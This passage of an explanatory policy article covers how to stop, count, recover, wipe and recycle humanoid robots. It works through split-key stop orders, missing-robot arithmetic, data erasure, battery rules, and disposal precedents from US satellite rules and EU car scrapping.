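One option is to split the authority to use it. Suppose five people hold keys, each key has a 1% chance of being in an attacker's hands, and each honest holder has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes. If these chances are independent, the number of keys needed for an order makes a large difference:

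| Keys needed | Chance that an attacker has enough | Chance that enough holders answer in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 99.999% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 59% |

In this invented example, requiring three of the five keys instead of one makes misuse about 5,000 times less likely, and the holders could still act in time in about 99 cases out of 100. The weak point is the assumption that the keys are independent. If all five holders work for one company and log in through the same system, an attacker who breaks into that system may get all five keys. The holders should therefore belong to different organisations, such as the maker, a safety regulator and an emergency service. In a coup, a government might control the regulator and the emergency service, so it would be wise to give some keys to people it can't easily replace.

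Designers can also limit the damage a stolen stop order could do. The channel could accept only "finish safely and sit", with no command for steering. It could require separate orders for each city, so that one mistake couldn't halt a whole country's robots. Hospital staff could have a switch that returns their own robots to work after a false alarm. But each limit makes the channel less useful in a real emergency. Without steering, nobody could move a faulty robot away from a gas leak, and an accomplice of the hijackers could use the hospital's switch to restart its robots.

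Another design stops a robot automatically when it loses contact with an authority, much like the permits that expire unless someone renews them. The risk is that one failure stops many robots at once. If the reported cloud failure did cause the Wuhan stoppage, the cars there failed together because they all depended on a central system. A robot should be able to run without a connection long enough to finish its task and get somewhere safe, but this also gives a hijacked robot more time to act before it stops.

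### Counting the robots that don't come back

Even a successful stop order would leave many robots to find. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in use and orders all of them to stop. If 98% obey, and people recover 95% of those that stopped, the result is:

| Result | Calculation | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped and recovered | 10,000 × 0.98 × 0.95 | 9,310 |
| Stopped but missing | 10,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 | 490 |
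| Not stopped | 10,000 × 0.02 | 200 |

The maker could truthfully announce that 98% of its robots had stopped while 690 were still out of its hands. The 200 are the more urgent problem because they can still act. Their owners can switch them off if they are scattered across a country and only have faulty radios, but 200 robots in one port may be enough for an attack.

The 490 unrecovered robots are a less immediate danger. A stopped robot can do nothing until somebody restarts it, but a thief could sell its parts or fit it with a new computer. Raising the recovery rate from 95% to 99% would reduce the number of unrecovered robots to 98. Technicians might find some of these through the register, though it would list the wrong operator for some of them.

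In an emergency, the 98% figure could be badly misleading, because the robots that failed to stop would not be a random sample. Suppose hijackers had replaced the software on 2,000 of 10,000 robots. If none of those stopped and 98% of the other 8,000 did, 2,160 robots would still be running. The hijacked robots might also report that they had stopped, so the first count could look normal. Somebody has to check a sample in person, and a depot should count a robot as recovered only after authenticating its chip.

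### Erasing the data and releasing the bindings

China's life-cycle standard calls for erasing a robot's data and releasing its "bindings", or links to accounts and other systems, before recycling, 周 reports. The proposed mandatory standard on ethics would require the erasure to be irreversible and define the duties of recyclers, according to Global Times.

A household robot may hold maps of the home, recordings of conversations and video of people undressing. If its old account remains linked, a former owner might still be able to see through its cameras after someone repairs and resells it. Releasing the bindings prevents this, but it also makes the robot easier to sell, including by a thief. The maker should therefore withdraw the robot's authority to run before anyone releases its bindings. Otherwise, erasing the robot may make it more useful to a buyer than it was when locked.

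NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes three kinds of erasure: ordinary overwriting, stronger methods that resist recovery in a laboratory, and physical destruction of the storage. A technician can make a robot's recordings unreadable in seconds by destroying the encryption key, but only if the robot has encrypted them from its first day and nobody has copied the key. A recycler can check an erasure by trying to read the storage on another computer, since the robot's own report is unreliable if its software is faulty or hostile.

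Erasing the robot's data does not delete copies stored elsewhere. The maker may have recordings on its servers, and the care home would need separate proof from the maker that it had deleted them. Destroying the robot would also not remove the recordings' influence on any model trained on them, including models used in other robots.

### Batteries and electronic waste

Recyclers have to remove the battery before shredding a robot, because a damaged lithium battery can catch fire. EU rules on electronic waste already require this. From February 2027, the EU is due to require a digital passport for each industrial battery above 2 kilowatt-hours, recording what it contains and what becomes of it. The Unitree G1's battery, at 0.42 kilowatt-hours, is well below that threshold, but the batteries in larger humanoids may exceed it.

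The amount of waste is small so far. Scrapping 100,000 humanoids weighing 30 kg each would produce 3,000 tonnes. The UN's Global E-waste Monitor estimates that the world discarded 62 million tonnes of electronic equipment in 2022, of which only about 22% was documented as collected and recycled. A rate that low for humanoids would be more than an environmental problem, because some of the undocumented robots might still be able to walk.

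Recycling rules also have different aims from decommissioning. EU policy encourages recyclers to repair and reuse equipment where possible, which saves materials. Reusing the motors and frame makes sense when a humanoid is retired normally, but after a hijacking the authorities might want those parts destroyed, or at least recorded, in case the attackers tried to buy them back. A rule could allow reuse by default and let a regulator suspend reuse for a particular model.

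### Satellites, cars and the cost of disposal

The best time to decide who will scrap a robot is before anyone switches it on, while the maker still exists and wants permission to sell it. Regulators already do something similar for satellites and cars.

In 2022, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule that satellites in low orbit must leave it within five years of ending their missions. The older guideline allowed 25 years. Operators that want an American licence have to explain their disposal plans before launch. Satellites need this planning because nobody can easily collect them afterwards, so the operator has to keep enough fuel for the last manoeuvre.

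An operator can plan to keep a reserve and still run short. In 2023, the FCC fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving a satellite well below the disposal orbit it had promised in a plan the FCC approved. The satellite had run too low on fuel to get there. The five-year rule didn't apply, because it covers only much lower orbits. The Waymo cars that ran out of charge on the Fourth of July had a similar problem, though a car is much easier to tow than a satellite. A rule for humanoids could require them to keep enough charge to reach a safe place and sit down.

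Cars are a better comparison for robots owned by members of the public. Under EU law, the last owner can take an old car to an authorised treatment facility, normally without charge. The facility issues a certificate of destruction, which the authorities need before they remove the scrapped car from the register. If the car has no value left, its maker pays all or much of the cost.

| | US satellite rule | EU certificate of destruction |
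|---|---|---|
| When the duty is fixed | Before launch | By law, before the car's first use |
| Who must act | The satellite's operator | The last owner and a treatment facility |
| Evidence of disposal | The satellite's tracked orbit | A certificate from the facility |
| Main weakness | The satellite may fail before it can be moved | Owners can export or dismantle a car without reporting it |

The European Commission has estimated that about 3.5 million cars disappear from the EU's records each year without proof of destruction or export. A humanoid is much easier to hide than a car, so a certificate alone would probably work less well for robots. Owners would have more reason to get one if they paid a small yearly registration fee until they did. A deposit refunded when the robot is returned might also bring in some of the 490 missing ones.

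The EU's electronic-waste law partly settles who pays for disposal when the maker no longer exists. A producer has to guarantee money for the future disposal of household equipment when it puts that equipment on the market. It can use recycling insurance, a blocked bank account or a shared scheme that continues if one member fails. A humanoid sold to families would probably need such a guarantee, but one sold only to warehouses might not. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, and the states that have their own laws mostly wrote them for televisions and computers.

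Ordinary recycling money would not cover a search for missing robots. If it costs $300 to collect and scrap a robot that its owner hands over, and $2,000 to trace a missing one, then in the example of 10,000 robots, scrapping the 9,310 handed over would cost about $2.8 million and tracing the 490 missing would add nearly $1 million. Setting aside $400 for each robot when it is sold, a little over 1% of the price of a $30,000 machine, would cover both. The 200 that never stopped would need police or soldiers, and a maker could insure against that cost only if an insurer was willing to price the risk of a hijacking.
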